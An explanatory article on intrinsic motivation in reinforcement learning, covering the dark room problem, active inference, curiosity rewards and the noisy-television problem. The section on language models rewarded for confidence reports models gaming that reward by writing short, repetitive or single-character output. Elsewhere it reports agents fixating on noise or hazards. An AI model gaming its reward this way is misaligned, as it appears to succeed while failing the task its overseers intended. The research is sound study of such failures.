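# How doing nothing can satisfy an intrinsic objective, and how survival needs change what agents learn

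## Intrinsic objectives and environments where inaction is safe

In machine learning, intrinsic motivation means rewarding a system for a property of its own experience, such as how novel or controllable it is, instead of for a task that a person has set. The term comes from psychology, where it describes things people do for their own sake, like play. Researchers use intrinsic motivation mainly to get systems to explore and learn reusable skills without writing a separate reward for each skill. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) cites early examples such as Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM, which used rules of thumb about what is interesting to direct its search, and the curiosity methods that Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1991.

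A system can often score very well on an intrinsic objective by doing something trivial. Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018), in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, describe a system built to minimise its own surprise. It could do this by learning an advanced model of the world, but switching off its senses would be simpler. Animals can rarely rely on such trivial solutions, because they have to eat. The AI researcher Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that all rewards based on information have this problem, that changing the agent is unlikely to fix it, and that artificial environments should therefore have limited energy and resources, as real ones do. Whether that works depends on the agent's objective and on exactly how the environment penalises inaction.

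### Agents, policies and return

Most of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step *t*, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a number *r*ₜ, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. It may be deterministic ("in this room, turn left") or assign a probability to each action.

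The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 12% of its undiscounted value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. In general, a constant reward *c* at every step adds up to *c*/(1 − γ). Trivial behaviour is easy to repeat, so its small rewards can add up to a large return. With γ = 0.99, a policy that collects 0.1 at every step has a return of 10, which is more than a policy gets by completing a difficult task for a single reward of 8.

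Barto argues that reward can come from inside an animal or robot, even though textbook diagrams place the "critic" that scores the agent in the environment. In the formal theory, the "agent" is only the part of the animal or robot that learns from reward, and the "environment" is everything else, including the rest of the nervous system. The learning algorithm works the same way whether the reward is based on food or surprise. A better algorithm therefore does not correct a badly chosen objective, and if standing still earns the highest return, it will learn to stand still sooner.

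### Task rewards and intrinsic objectives

A task reward encodes what a designer wants done. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, use the example of a dishwashing robot. Its engineer might reward it for each clean, unbroken dish, then add a bonus for delicate glassware and a penalty for noise, all with arbitrary weights. If the robot's owner moves it to a student canteen with no delicate glasses, the reward no longer fits the job.

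An intrinsic objective is a quantity that the agent tries to maximise and computes from its own experience, predictive model or degree of control, with no task reward. The same formula can therefore be used in a kitchen, a maze or a video game. Many of these rewards also change as the agent learns, whereas a reward for washing dishes stays fixed. For example, a picture stops being novel once the agent has seen it, and the entropy-based reward that Moreno-Bote and colleagues discuss changes with the agent's policy.

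Intrinsic motivation is easily confused with internal motivation. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan separate the two with the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment by parents has an external reason, while one who works to get a dream job years later has an internal reason. Both are extrinsically motivated, because the homework is a means to something else. A child who works because the problems are enjoyable is intrinsically motivated. To make this distinction usable for robots, Oudeyer and Kaplan borrow from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne and require that an intrinsic reward depend on comparisons between pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. A reward for finding surprising situations of any kind meets this requirement, but a reward for finding food to keep the metabolism in balance does not, because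 it presupposes that a certain signal stands for energy.

Belikov uses a looser definition, which counts any reward that the agent can compute from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. By that standard, an agent that senses its own energy level could have an intrinsic reward for staying fed. The stricter definition is more helpful here because it separates curiosity from hunger, so one can ask what each contributes. Gianluca Baldassarre, quoted in *Learning autonomy in two or three steps*, makes a similar distinction for animals, in which extrinsic motivations respond to needs that the brain detects in the body, and intrinsic ones to changes in knowledge and skill that it detects in itself. In his account, the skills help the animal meet its needs later.

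Under the strict definition, an intrinsic reward ignores what signals mean, so television static and an unexplored landscape earn the same score whenever their relevant statistics match.

### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory supply most of those statistics. The entropy of a random outcome *Y* is

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and the answer comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The term −log₂ *p*(*y*) is the surprise of one particular outcome, which is large when the outcome was improbable. Entropy is thus the average surprise of an observer who knows the true probabilities.

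Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an agent's action *A* and the state *S*′ that follows it, starting from a given current state, it is

*I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*).

The last term is the entropy that remains in the next state once the action is known. For example, an agent might set a lamp's two-position switch to on or off with equal probability. If the lamp always matches the switch, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it does the opposite one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information drops to 0.53 bits. If it flickers at random whatever the agent does, its entropy is still 1 bit, but its mutual information with the action is 0.

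A flickering lamp and a lamp the agent controls score about the same on a measure of variety but very differently on a measure of control. Belikov points out that, as a result, agents that seek prediction errors can get stuck in front of a source of noise, while agents that seek control can get stuck on a switch with many settings.

### Survival pressure and degenerate solutions

We can test whether inaction is safe in an environment by counting how many steps an agent stays alive and able to act under the inactive policy, which always chooses the action that changes nothing. The environment exerts survival pressure if this number is small, and inaction is safe if the agent can continue indefinitely.

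The test includes "able to act" because an agent can lose that ability without dying biologically. Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat death and an empty battery alike, as states in which the only action left is staying put. Formal models usually represent these as absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. The loss can also be gradual. In Belikov's proposed environment, low energy first makes the agent's movements unreliable or disables some of them.

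How soon an inactive agent must die for its death to affect learning depends on how heavily its objective discounts future rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, every step of life earns the same positive reward, and the reward is zero after death, an inactive agent that dies after 50 steps loses about 60% of the return it would have earned by living forever. One that dies after 1,000 steps loses less than 0.01%, a difference that will hardly affect learning. If every step of life instead earns a negative reward, and death still earns zero, dying early increases the return.

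A limited energy supply creates survival pressure only if it runs down even while the agent does nothing. A battery that drains only when the motors run penalises movement and leaves a motionless agent safe, which makes inaction more attractive than if movement used no energy.

Survival pressure is supposed to prevent one kind of degenerate solution. A degenerate solution is a policy that scores at or near the maximum of an objective while showing none of the behaviour the objective was meant to produce. Whether a policy is degenerate therefore depends on what the designer wanted. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a familiarity motivation, which gives more reward the smaller the agent's prediction error, and they count it as intrinsic although it will typically not drive exploration. An agent with this motivation that settles in the most predictable spot available is working as intended if the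 designer wanted a creature that seeks out the familiar, but its policy is degenerate if the designer wanted an explorer. Learning has not failed in either case. An agent that sits still because it has not yet discovered anything better might improve with more training, whereas an agent in a degenerate solution has little or nothing left to gain.

Some degenerate solutions involve action. An agent may flick one switch back and forth at every step, or walk across a room to stand in front of a noisy screen. The test for survival pressure doesn't detect these trivial activities because it covers only an agent that never acts. That agent may die quickly in an environment where another could survive by watching static all day and stopping twice to eat.

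### Two meanings of "homeostatic"

The word "homeostatic" has different meanings in discussions of intrinsic objectives and of survival needs. In physiology, homeostasis is the maintenance of bodily variables such as temperature at suitable levels, and *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* uses the term this way. A homeostatic reward in this sense depends on how close these variables are to their set points.

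In writing on intrinsic motivation, "homeostatic" can describe any motivation that, once satiated, lets behaviour settle into an equilibrium. A heterostatic motivation keeps pushing the agent out of its habitual states. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) takes this distinction from Oudeyer and Kaplan. Minimising surprise is homeostatic in this sense, even for a program that has no temperature or energy to regulate, and curiosity is the standard heterostatic example.

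The meanings became confused because hunger fits both. In the 1950s, some psychologists tried to explain exploration as another drive like hunger. According to Kaplan and Oudeyer's *Intrinsically motivated machines*, the psychologist Robert White replied in 1959 that exploration is not homeostatic. By their account, he argued that the tendency to explore is never satiated and that it does not respond to a disturbance of the body. These are separate claims, and either can be true of an artificial agent without the other.

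An agent may end up in a dark room even if its motivation can never be satiated. Yu and colleagues consider an agent that picks the actions with the most informative outcomes but keeps no record of what it has already seen. They conclude that it would become fixated on a limited set of outcomes, so it could spend its life in one place.

An agent can remain active even when its motivation can be satisfied. Guttenberg and colleagues suggest that homeostatic motivations become productive under constraints that are hard to satisfy, because both the constraint and the motivation shape the resulting behaviour. For example, a meal completely satisfies an animal's hunger, but its body keeps burning energy, so it has to look for food again a few hours later.

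### A toy room

We can compare objectives on equal terms in a small imaginary room with four places. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or walk to any of the other three. Walking takes one step and always succeeds. The agent observes only the place where it is standing.

| Place | What the agent observes | What the agent can change by staying |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | The same blank wall at every step | Nothing |
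| Screen | One of 8 pictures, with a new random draw at every step and equal chances for all | Nothing, since no action affects the next picture |
| Panel | The panel's current setting | The setting: the agent picks any of 16, and the panel shows exactly that one at the next step |
| Food | The same store of food at every step | Nothing, for the time being |

One of the 16 choices is to leave the panel as it is, so an agent can be inactive there too. An agent that starts in front of the screen and never moves is both inactive and watching noise. An agent that starts in the corner has to take one step to reach the pictures, and after that it is as still as before.

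The food has no use yet because the agent has no energy store to refill. Nothing in the room can injure the agent either, so if it starts in the corner and never moves, it will still be alive there after a million steps and able to walk to any of the other places.

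## Minimising surprise and the dark room problem

Suppose the only objective of the agent in the toy room is to keep its surprise low. Its reward at each step is log₂ *p*(*o*), the negative of its surprise, where *p*(*o*) is the probability its model gave to observation *o*. This reward is never above 0.

An agent that has learned how the room works can predict with certainty that it will see the blank wall if it stays in the corner, so its surprise there is 0 bits a step. At the screen, its best prediction gives each of the 8 pictures a probability of 1/8, so its surprise is log₂ 8 = 3 bits a step however long it watches. If the reward is negative surprise and γ = 0.99, the return is 0 for staying in the corner and −300 for staying at the screen. No policy can have a return above 0, so staying in the corner is optimal.

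The food and the panel also produce 0 bits of surprise, since the agent can predict both perfectly. It could even change the panel's setting at every step without any surprise, but the objective doesn't reward it for doing so. While the agent is still learning, the objective favours staying in the corner, because there is only one view to learn there, compared with 16 settings at the panel.

### The dark room objection

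The problem is best known as an objection to theories of the brain. According to predictive processing, a family of such theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces its errors by revising the predictions or acting to make them come true. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle extends this idea to all living things. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), which applies the principle to agents that choose between courses of action, holds that agents must minimise surprise to maintain homeostasis and survive.

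An organism usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate. Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, give an equation that rearranges to

*F* = −log *P*(*o*) + *D*(*Q*(*x*) ‖ *P*(*x* | *o*)).

The first term is surprise. In the second, *Q*(*x*) is the organism's current belief about the causes *x* of its observation, and *P*(*x* | *o*) is the belief it would hold if it reasoned perfectly. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. Perception lowers free energy by improving the belief, and action lowers it by changing what the organism observes. Theories that explain action this way are called active inference.

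The dark room objection is that animals that minimised surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, whereas real animals play and explore. An animal that stayed in the room would also starve, although it is debatable whether death would surprise it. In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) separates three complaints that people conflate. The first is that an agent that minimises surprise should avoid all stimulation. The second is that, even if something gets the agent out of the room, minimising surprise seems too poor a motive to produce play and exploration. The third is that defenders may be able to answer the first two only by making the theory so flexible that it has no empirical content.

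### Surprise relative to a model

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the objection as a conversation in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*. Thornton, who plays the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If an agent calculates probabilities only from how often it receives each kind of raw sensory data, its best strategy is to block out the data or find the least stimulating place. If it can interpret the data with any model at all, the problem disappears, but then "agents reduce surprise" seems true by definition.

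Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. He distinguishes *H*(*s*), the entropy of the sensory signals alone, from *H*(*s* | *m*), the average surprise of an agent with model *m*. A dark room has a low *H*(*s*), but a creature whose body and brain evolved to expect food, warmth and movement would find it very surprising. He compares this to a spectator who arrives at a football ground for a match and is surprised to find it empty, even though very little is happening there.

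We can build such a model into the toy agent. Suppose it always expects to see food with probability 1/2, the blank wall with probability 1/8, and each of the 8 pictures and 16 panel settings with probability 1/64. Its surprise per step is now 3 bits in the corner, 1 bit at the food, and 6 bits at the screen or panel. The agent leaves the corner, although the wall is as unchanging as before, and then stands next to the food forever. This behaviour is no more varied than standing in the corner. To make it more varied, we would have to give the agent a model that predicts variety. Friston makes the same point about animals, whose models must include wandering between different sensory states because they evolved in a changing world.

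The reply also requires that some expectations resist learning. Suppose the toy agent starts with the same probabilities but treats them as if based on 8 past observations, and updates them with each new one. After seeing the wall *n* times in a row, it gives the wall a probability of (1 + *n*)/(8 + *n*). After 100 steps in the corner, seeing the wall produces about 0.1 bits of surprise, and seeing the food would produce almost 4.8. The agent has learned to expect the dark room and now hardly expects food. Animals can't revise all their expectations this easily, because some are part of their anatomy. Friston's example is the eye, whose receptors respond to certain wavelengths and so embody an assumption about what light there will be.

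Friston accepts that some creatures should stay in the dark, and cites animals that have evolved to live in caves. He admits that his answer is deliberately tautological, since it amounts to saying dark-room agents can exist only if they can survive in dark rooms. He compares this to natural selection, where organisms are here because they are fit and count as fit because they are here.

Thornton isn't satisfied, and imagines four camera robots at a football stadium that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image. The first judges colours by how light falls on solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second relies on the statistics of the image, finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third expects texture, and wanders around until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The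 fourth understands football, realises that the blob is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. We can therefore predict almost nothing about what a robot will do from the fact that it minimises surprise.

Andy Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, answers that robots under selection pressure could not measure surprise in just any way, because only those that acted suitably would survive. This is a good answer for animals, but an artificial agent has no evolutionary history unless its designer simulates one, so the designer has to supply the expectations that make it leave the corner.

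### Sun and Firestone's charge

Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020, arguing that the standard replies risk making predictive processing untestable and empty, as Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) report in *Curious Inferences*, a response to their article. If a theorist can explain any behaviour by saying that the animal must have expected it, "surprising" just means "what this animal avoids". Sun and Firestone also rejected the idea that animals leave dark rooms only because exploring reduces their prediction errors later. People ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and neither seems to reduce prediction errors even in the long run.

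*Controlled optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) is one response, and according to Seth and colleagues it emphasises the principled role of "optimistic predictions" in driving action. An animal that predicts it will be well fed acts to make this true, which explains why a hungry animal does not simply get used to the dark room. This explanation avoids the charge of redefinition if we can find out what the animal predicts without watching what it chooses. For example, physiologists can measure the range of body temperatures in which a mouse stays healthy. If we use that range as the mouse's prediction, the theory could turn out to be wrong about where the mouse goes. If we instead infer the prediction from where the mouse went, Sun and Firestone's charge of redefinition is correct.

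Seth and colleagues argue instead that an agent that must minimise its prediction error over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave a dark room to gather information even though its errors rise for a while. They add that theorists can state this precisely enough to make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements. They concede that the approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They also describe the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, not a testable hypothesis itself. This answers the charge of emptiness for particular models, because they can fail tests, but largely concedes it for the principle.

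Their argument for curiosity also holds only if something will eventually force the agent in the toy room out of its corner, such as hunger or the kind of disturbance used in some work on surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the agent can keep its error at exactly 0 for the rest of its life by staying there, and no information about the panel could lower that. An agent that can safely do nothing will explore only if it gets a separate reward for information.

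### Expected free energy

Active inference provides one. When an agent compares plans, it calculates the expected free energy *G* of each plan and favours those with the lowest. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, breaks it into two terms. For a plan π at one future step, they are

*G*(π) = E[−log *P*(*o*)] − E[*D*(*Q*(*s* | *o*, π) ‖ *Q*(*s* | π))],

where E is the average over what the agent expects to happen under the plan. In the first term, *P*(*o*) is a distribution over the observations that the agent "prefers", so the term is large when the plan leads to outcomes that the agent does not prefer. The second term is the expected information gain. It measures how much the agent's belief about the hidden state *s* would change once it saw *o*. Because of the minus sign, plans that teach the agent more have a lower *G*.

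The toy agent's fixed expectations can serve as its preferences. Suppose also that it treats the current picture on the screen as a hidden fact that it discovers by looking. Looking at the screen then narrows 8 equally likely possibilities to 1, a gain of 3 bits. Everywhere else, the agent already knows what it will see.

| Place | Expected surprise under the preferences | Information gain | *G* |
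|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Screen | 6 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Panel, left on one setting | 6 bits | 0 bits | 6 bits |
| Food | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

With both terms, the agent goes to the food and stays there. If we remove the information gain, it still does this, but it has no reason to investigate places it does not yet understand. If we remove the preferences by making all 26 observations equally preferred, the first term is the same everywhere and only information gain matters. Kiefer notes that minimising *G* then maximises the mutual information between states and observations. In this room, the agent would watch random pictures forever. If it treats the pictures as meaningless noise, the gain is 0 everywhere, and the agent has no reason to prefer any place, including the corner.

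Some versions of the formula also include terms that reward the agent for learning how its environment works, which Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) call novelty in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. The novelty reward would lead an untrained agent to leave the corner and try the panel, but it disappears once the agent knows what the panel does. From then on, the preferences largely determine where the agent ends up.

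The preferences also contain the agent's set points. Suppose an agent prefers body temperatures that follow a bell curve around 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The first term of *G* is then 2(*T* − 37)² plus a constant, in natural-log units, so it is 2 units higher at 38 °C than at 37 °C, and 8 units higher at 39 °C than at 37 °C. The term therefore resembles a homeostatic reward, and Kiefer says such preferences can work like explicit rewards. By Oudeyer and Kaplan's strict definition, this half of expected free energy is not intrinsic, because it matters that the signal is a temperature.

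Torresan and colleagues showed how much these preferences matter by giving different ones to four types of agent. The agents had to get from one corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite corner in four moves, without knowing in advance what their moves did. Each type had 10 agents, and each agent had 200 attempts. Agents with a strong preference for a particular square at each step all succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards. Agents with a preference only for the final square were less reliable, and their success rate dropped sharply around the fiftieth attempt, but they learned more about the grid and eventually found all six routes. The grid is tiny and nothing in it threatens the agents, but the experiment shows that a strong enough preference can suppress the exploration that the other terms encourage. Torresan and colleagues point out that designers generally have to specify the preferences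 in advance, because these agents cannot learn what they should do.

An agent that derives its preferences from its own experience can still end up in the dark room. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that prefers whatever transitions its world model considers likely, averaged over its actions. If this agent minimised expected free energy in the usual way, it would favour predictable places, which the paper identifies as the dark room problem. The paper proposes adjusting a scaling parameter so that the agent selects actions it expects to improve its model. In effect, the designers have to make the agent seek information, because a preference for the familiar does not lead it to do so.

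### Baltieri and Buckley's agents

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) investigate the problem by simulating an agent that uses active inference. They define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised the weighted sum of its prediction errors. In their view, the paradox arises mainly from the traditional belief that an agent should have an accurate model of the world. If accuracy is the goal, an empty place is ideal. In a commentary from the same year, *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, they recommend simpler models that describe how an agent's sensations relate to its movements.

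Their earlier 2017 simulation shows how such a model works. The agent was a round vehicle with two noisy light sensors and two motors. Baltieri and Buckley gave it one rule, to expect each wheel to turn at a speed that matched the brightness on the opposite side. When the light was on the left, the vehicle expected its right wheel to turn faster and made it do so, which turned the vehicle towards the light. It did this without a map, a preferred brightness or any knowledge of where the light was.

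Ten vehicles started from random positions and orientations. They approached the light and sped up as they got closer. The free energy reached its minimum in less than 0.1 seconds, while the vehicle took about 2 seconds to reach the light. The vehicle kept moving because staying at the minimum required its wheels to keep matching its sensors, not because getting closer to the light reduced its free energy further.

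The same vehicle could also end up motionless. Its free energy was a sum of squared errors, each weighted by the agent's confidence. Baltieri and Buckley ran the vehicle again with a high weight on the errors between the believed and sensed wheel speeds and a low weight on the rule linking light to movement. The vehicle could then reduce its errors by believing that its wheels were still, and it stopped moving towards the light. They call this akinesia, the medical term for loss of movement.

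These results support the claim that an agent can minimise free energy without seeking out a dark room or having an accurate model of the world. They don't show that minimising free energy produces activity by itself, because the designers wrote the movement into the rule. Under the same rule, a vehicle in complete darkness would expect its wheels to be still, and could satisfy that expectation by not moving.

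### Language models rewarded for confidence

Researchers have run into a similar problem when training language models to reason. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In the usual training for mathematics and programming, the model earns a reward when its answer is correct. Since correct answers can be expensive to obtain, several groups have instead rewarded the model for being confident. One such reward is the negative entropy of its predictions, averaged over the *T* tokens of a response:

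*r* = −(1/*T*) Σ *H*(*p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position *t*. Another, called self-certainty, measures how far *p*ₜ is from giving every token the same probability. The model writes the text that it is predicting, so it can earn either reward by writing something easy to predict, much as the toy agent can walk to the corner.

Minimising entropy often works at first. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that it improved models of several families and sizes on five sets of mathematics and science questions. Some of the largest gains came from models that had scored close to zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so these gains may not reflect better reasoning. Models that already followed instructions well also improved.

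Confidence can help because a model is often more confident when it is right. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy minimisation is informative only if the model already gives a useful amount of probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems it is given. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) finds mathematically that all rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial preferences. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, sharpening pushes the first towards 100%. Accuracy on the problem then rises from 60% towards 100% if the first answer is right, or falls from 40% towards 0 if the second is right.

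*No Free Lunch* (2025) found that performance first improved with longer training and then declined, while the models used far fewer of the transitional words that accompany extended reasoning. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model trained to minimise entropy was, after a few updates, producing the same character whatever the prompt. This is very close to a dark room, since a model that always writes the same character can predict its own output perfectly.

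Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, measured the decline in detail. They trained a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems, using four different confidence rewards, and compared the results with training that rewarded programs for passing tests. On a separate set of programming problems, the model trained on token entropy peaked at 16.6% accuracy after 30 steps. That was slightly higher than the 15.4% that the model trained on test results reached after 100 steps. All four confidence rewards then levelled off or got worse, and the model trained on self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. The changes in the responses help explain why:

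| Measure | Early in training | Later, with confidence rewards | Later, with test results as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | About 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | About 5,300 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

The models had learned to give short responses, which earned higher confidence scores regardless of how hard the problem was. Jin and colleagues also tried using confidence rewards first and test results afterwards, but this did not significantly improve on using test results from the start. They recommend obtaining rewards that can be checked, or using confidence rewards only early in training. Their experiments used one small model, but He and colleagues observed the same rise and fall across the methods they tested. They found that its timing depended more on the starting model than on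 engineering choices.

Researchers have found ways to limit the damage. He and colleagues found that training on small, specialised sets of problems avoided collapse. They also got steady improvement from a reward that uses the fact that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Other researchers keep the internal reward but change it. One method in the survey combines majority voting with a reward for responses whose meaning is new. This novelty reward plays a role like information gain in expected free energy. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces the average confidence score with comparisons between responses, uses the results selectively, and reports better performance than earlier methods based on internal feedback.

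## Curiosity: watching noise, and running out of novelty

An agent rewarded for seeking surprise instead of avoiding it has no reason to stay in the corner. Researchers call this kind of reward curiosity and have proposed several formulas for it. The formulas differ mainly in what they reward after the agent has learned how its environment works. Some keep rewarding it for watching noise, and others eventually stop rewarding it at all.

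### Prediction error

The simplest curiosity reward is the agent's surprise at its next observation:

*r* = −log₂ *p*(*o*′ | *h*, *a*)

Here *o*′ is the next observation, *h* is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and *a* is its latest action. Many systems instead use the squared distance between the predicted and actual observation, which behaves similarly.

In the toy room, this reward initially produces exploration. Suppose the agent at first expects all 16 panel settings to be equally likely to appear, whichever one it picks. Suppose also that it learns what each choice does from a single try. Each untried setting then earns it log₂ 16 = 4 bits, more than the 3 bits it gets from a picture on the screen, so it tries every setting. After 16 tries, it can predict the panel perfectly and earns nothing more there.

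The screen's random pictures still give 3 bits a step, so watching them forever has a return of 300 if γ = 0.99. No policy can beat this once the agent knows the rest of the room, so the degenerate solution is to stand in front of the screen permanently.

### Novelty

A novelty reward depends on how often the agent has seen something before. A common version is

*r* = 1/√*N*(*o*),

where *N*(*o*) is the number of times the agent has seen observation *o*, including this time. The toy room has 26 possible observations (the wall, the food, 8 pictures and 16 panel settings). An agent that spends *T* steps in the corner collects about 2√*T* in total, while one that sees all 26 equally often collects about 2√(26*T*), or five times as much. Novelty therefore favours seeing everything, which is what the designer wanted.

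However, the reward shrinks with every visit. After a million evenly spread steps, the agent has seen each observation about 38,000 times and earns about 0.005 for another step, wherever it goes. All policies, including doing nothing, then earn nearly the same reward. If walking or pressing a button also carried a penalty of 0.01 per step, the agent would do best to stop moving.

Noise can prevent this decline. If the screen showed 100 dots, each randomly black or white, it could show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures. The agent would almost never see the same one twice, so it would earn the full reward of 1 at nearly every step. Designers can avoid this by measuring novelty on a simplified description of each observation. But Belikov warns that some systems also rescale novelty relative to the latest batch of experience, so small differences between increasingly similar episodes can keep earning large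 rewards while the agent explores less and less.

### Learning progress and information gain

Learning progress rewards the agent for improving its predictions. If *p*_old is the model before it learns from the latest observation and *p*_new is the model afterwards, the reward is

*r* = log₂ *p*_new(*o*′) − log₂ *p*_old(*o*′).

Suppose the agent estimates how common each picture is by counting, and starts as if it had already seen each one once. Its first look raises its estimated probability for the picture it sees from 1/8 to 2/9, which gives a reward of 0.83 bits. After 800 looks, another gives only about 0.01 bits, even though the pictures remain unpredictable. The agent also has nothing left to learn about the wall, the food or the panel, so every policy then has a return of about 0.

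Information gain, one of the two terms in expected free energy, can also serve as a reward by itself:

*r* = *D*(*q*(*z* | *o*′, *h*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*))

Here *z* is the hidden fact, and *p* and *q* are the agent's beliefs about it before and after the observation. Belikov explains why this should help with noise by splitting the agent's uncertainty about its next observation into two parts. One part would remain even if the agent knew *z*, and the other comes from not knowing *z*. Information gain measures only the second part, which should be a small share of the uncertainty about static but is large for an unexplored part of a map.

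Whether this works depends on what *z* is. If *z* is a permanent fact, such as what a button does, the agent can learn it only once. The agent's total expected gain over its lifetime can't exceed its initial uncertainty, so the reward runs out. If *z* can change, there is no such limit. Belikov's example is a fair die. Before each throw, the agent thinks all six faces are equally likely, and looking at the result removes that uncertainty. The agent therefore gains ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats (2.58 bits) from every throw, and can keep throwing forever.

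| Reward | At the screen | At the panel | After the agent knows the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 3 bits a step forever | 4 bits per new setting, then 0 | It watches the screen |
| Novelty | Shrinks as each picture becomes familiar | Shrinks as each setting becomes familiar | All policies nearly tie |
| Learning progress | 0.83 bits at first, then towards 0 | 4 bits per new setting, then 0 | All policies nearly tie |
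| Information gain about permanent facts | Shrinks towards 0 | 4 bits per new setting, then 0 | All policies nearly tie |
| Information gain that includes the current picture | 3 bits a step forever | 4 bits per new setting, then 0 | It watches the screen |

A designer could reward an agent only for learning permanent facts, but many changing facts are worth checking. A mouse has to find out whether a cat is nearby even if it checked an hour ago. The cat matters more than the die because it can eat the mouse, and a strictly intrinsic reward doesn't account for that danger.

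### The noisy television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in a wide range of simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. Most of the scores still went up during training, and an agent playing *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than agents that acted at random.

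Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity may work well in games because designers are good at guiding players through them. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. As more bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps knocking them out and scores points as a by-product.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nothing directly penalised dying. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal the goal of a game. For example, an agent that gets +1 for every step it is alive can score highly in *Breakout* without any curiosity. Without the signal, death was just another transition, which took the agent back to the beginning of the game. The agent had seen the opening many times and could predict it well, so dying earned it little intrinsic reward.

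This is a weak survival pressure, since it depends on what happens after death. If each death led to a new and unpredictable scene, the same reward would encourage the agent to die. Curiosity can also attract agents to danger. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2018 study, in which agents trained with a novelty reward positioned themselves next to hazards because such moments were rare. The researchers who discovered this behaviour called it "dancing with skulls".

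To test the effect of noise, Burda and colleagues put a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, so it could produce unpredictable pictures at any time. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), the television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal. Unlike the agent in the toy room, these agents could also earn a reward for completing the maze.

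### Filtering out the noise

One way to make an agent ignore a television is to remove from its observations anything it can't control. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM, 2017) trains a network to predict which action led from one observation to the next. To do this, the network has to pick out the features that reveal the agent's influence, and ICM rewards the agent only for errors in predicting those features. In the toy room, no action affects the next picture, so an ideal version of this filter would remove the pictures, and the agent would get no reward for watching the screen.

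A remote control gets around this filter, because the change of picture reveals what the agent did. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* that ICM still gets stuck on things that agents can't learn to predict. They say the same of random network distillation, a novelty method that rewards an agent when one network fails to reproduce another's output for the current observation.

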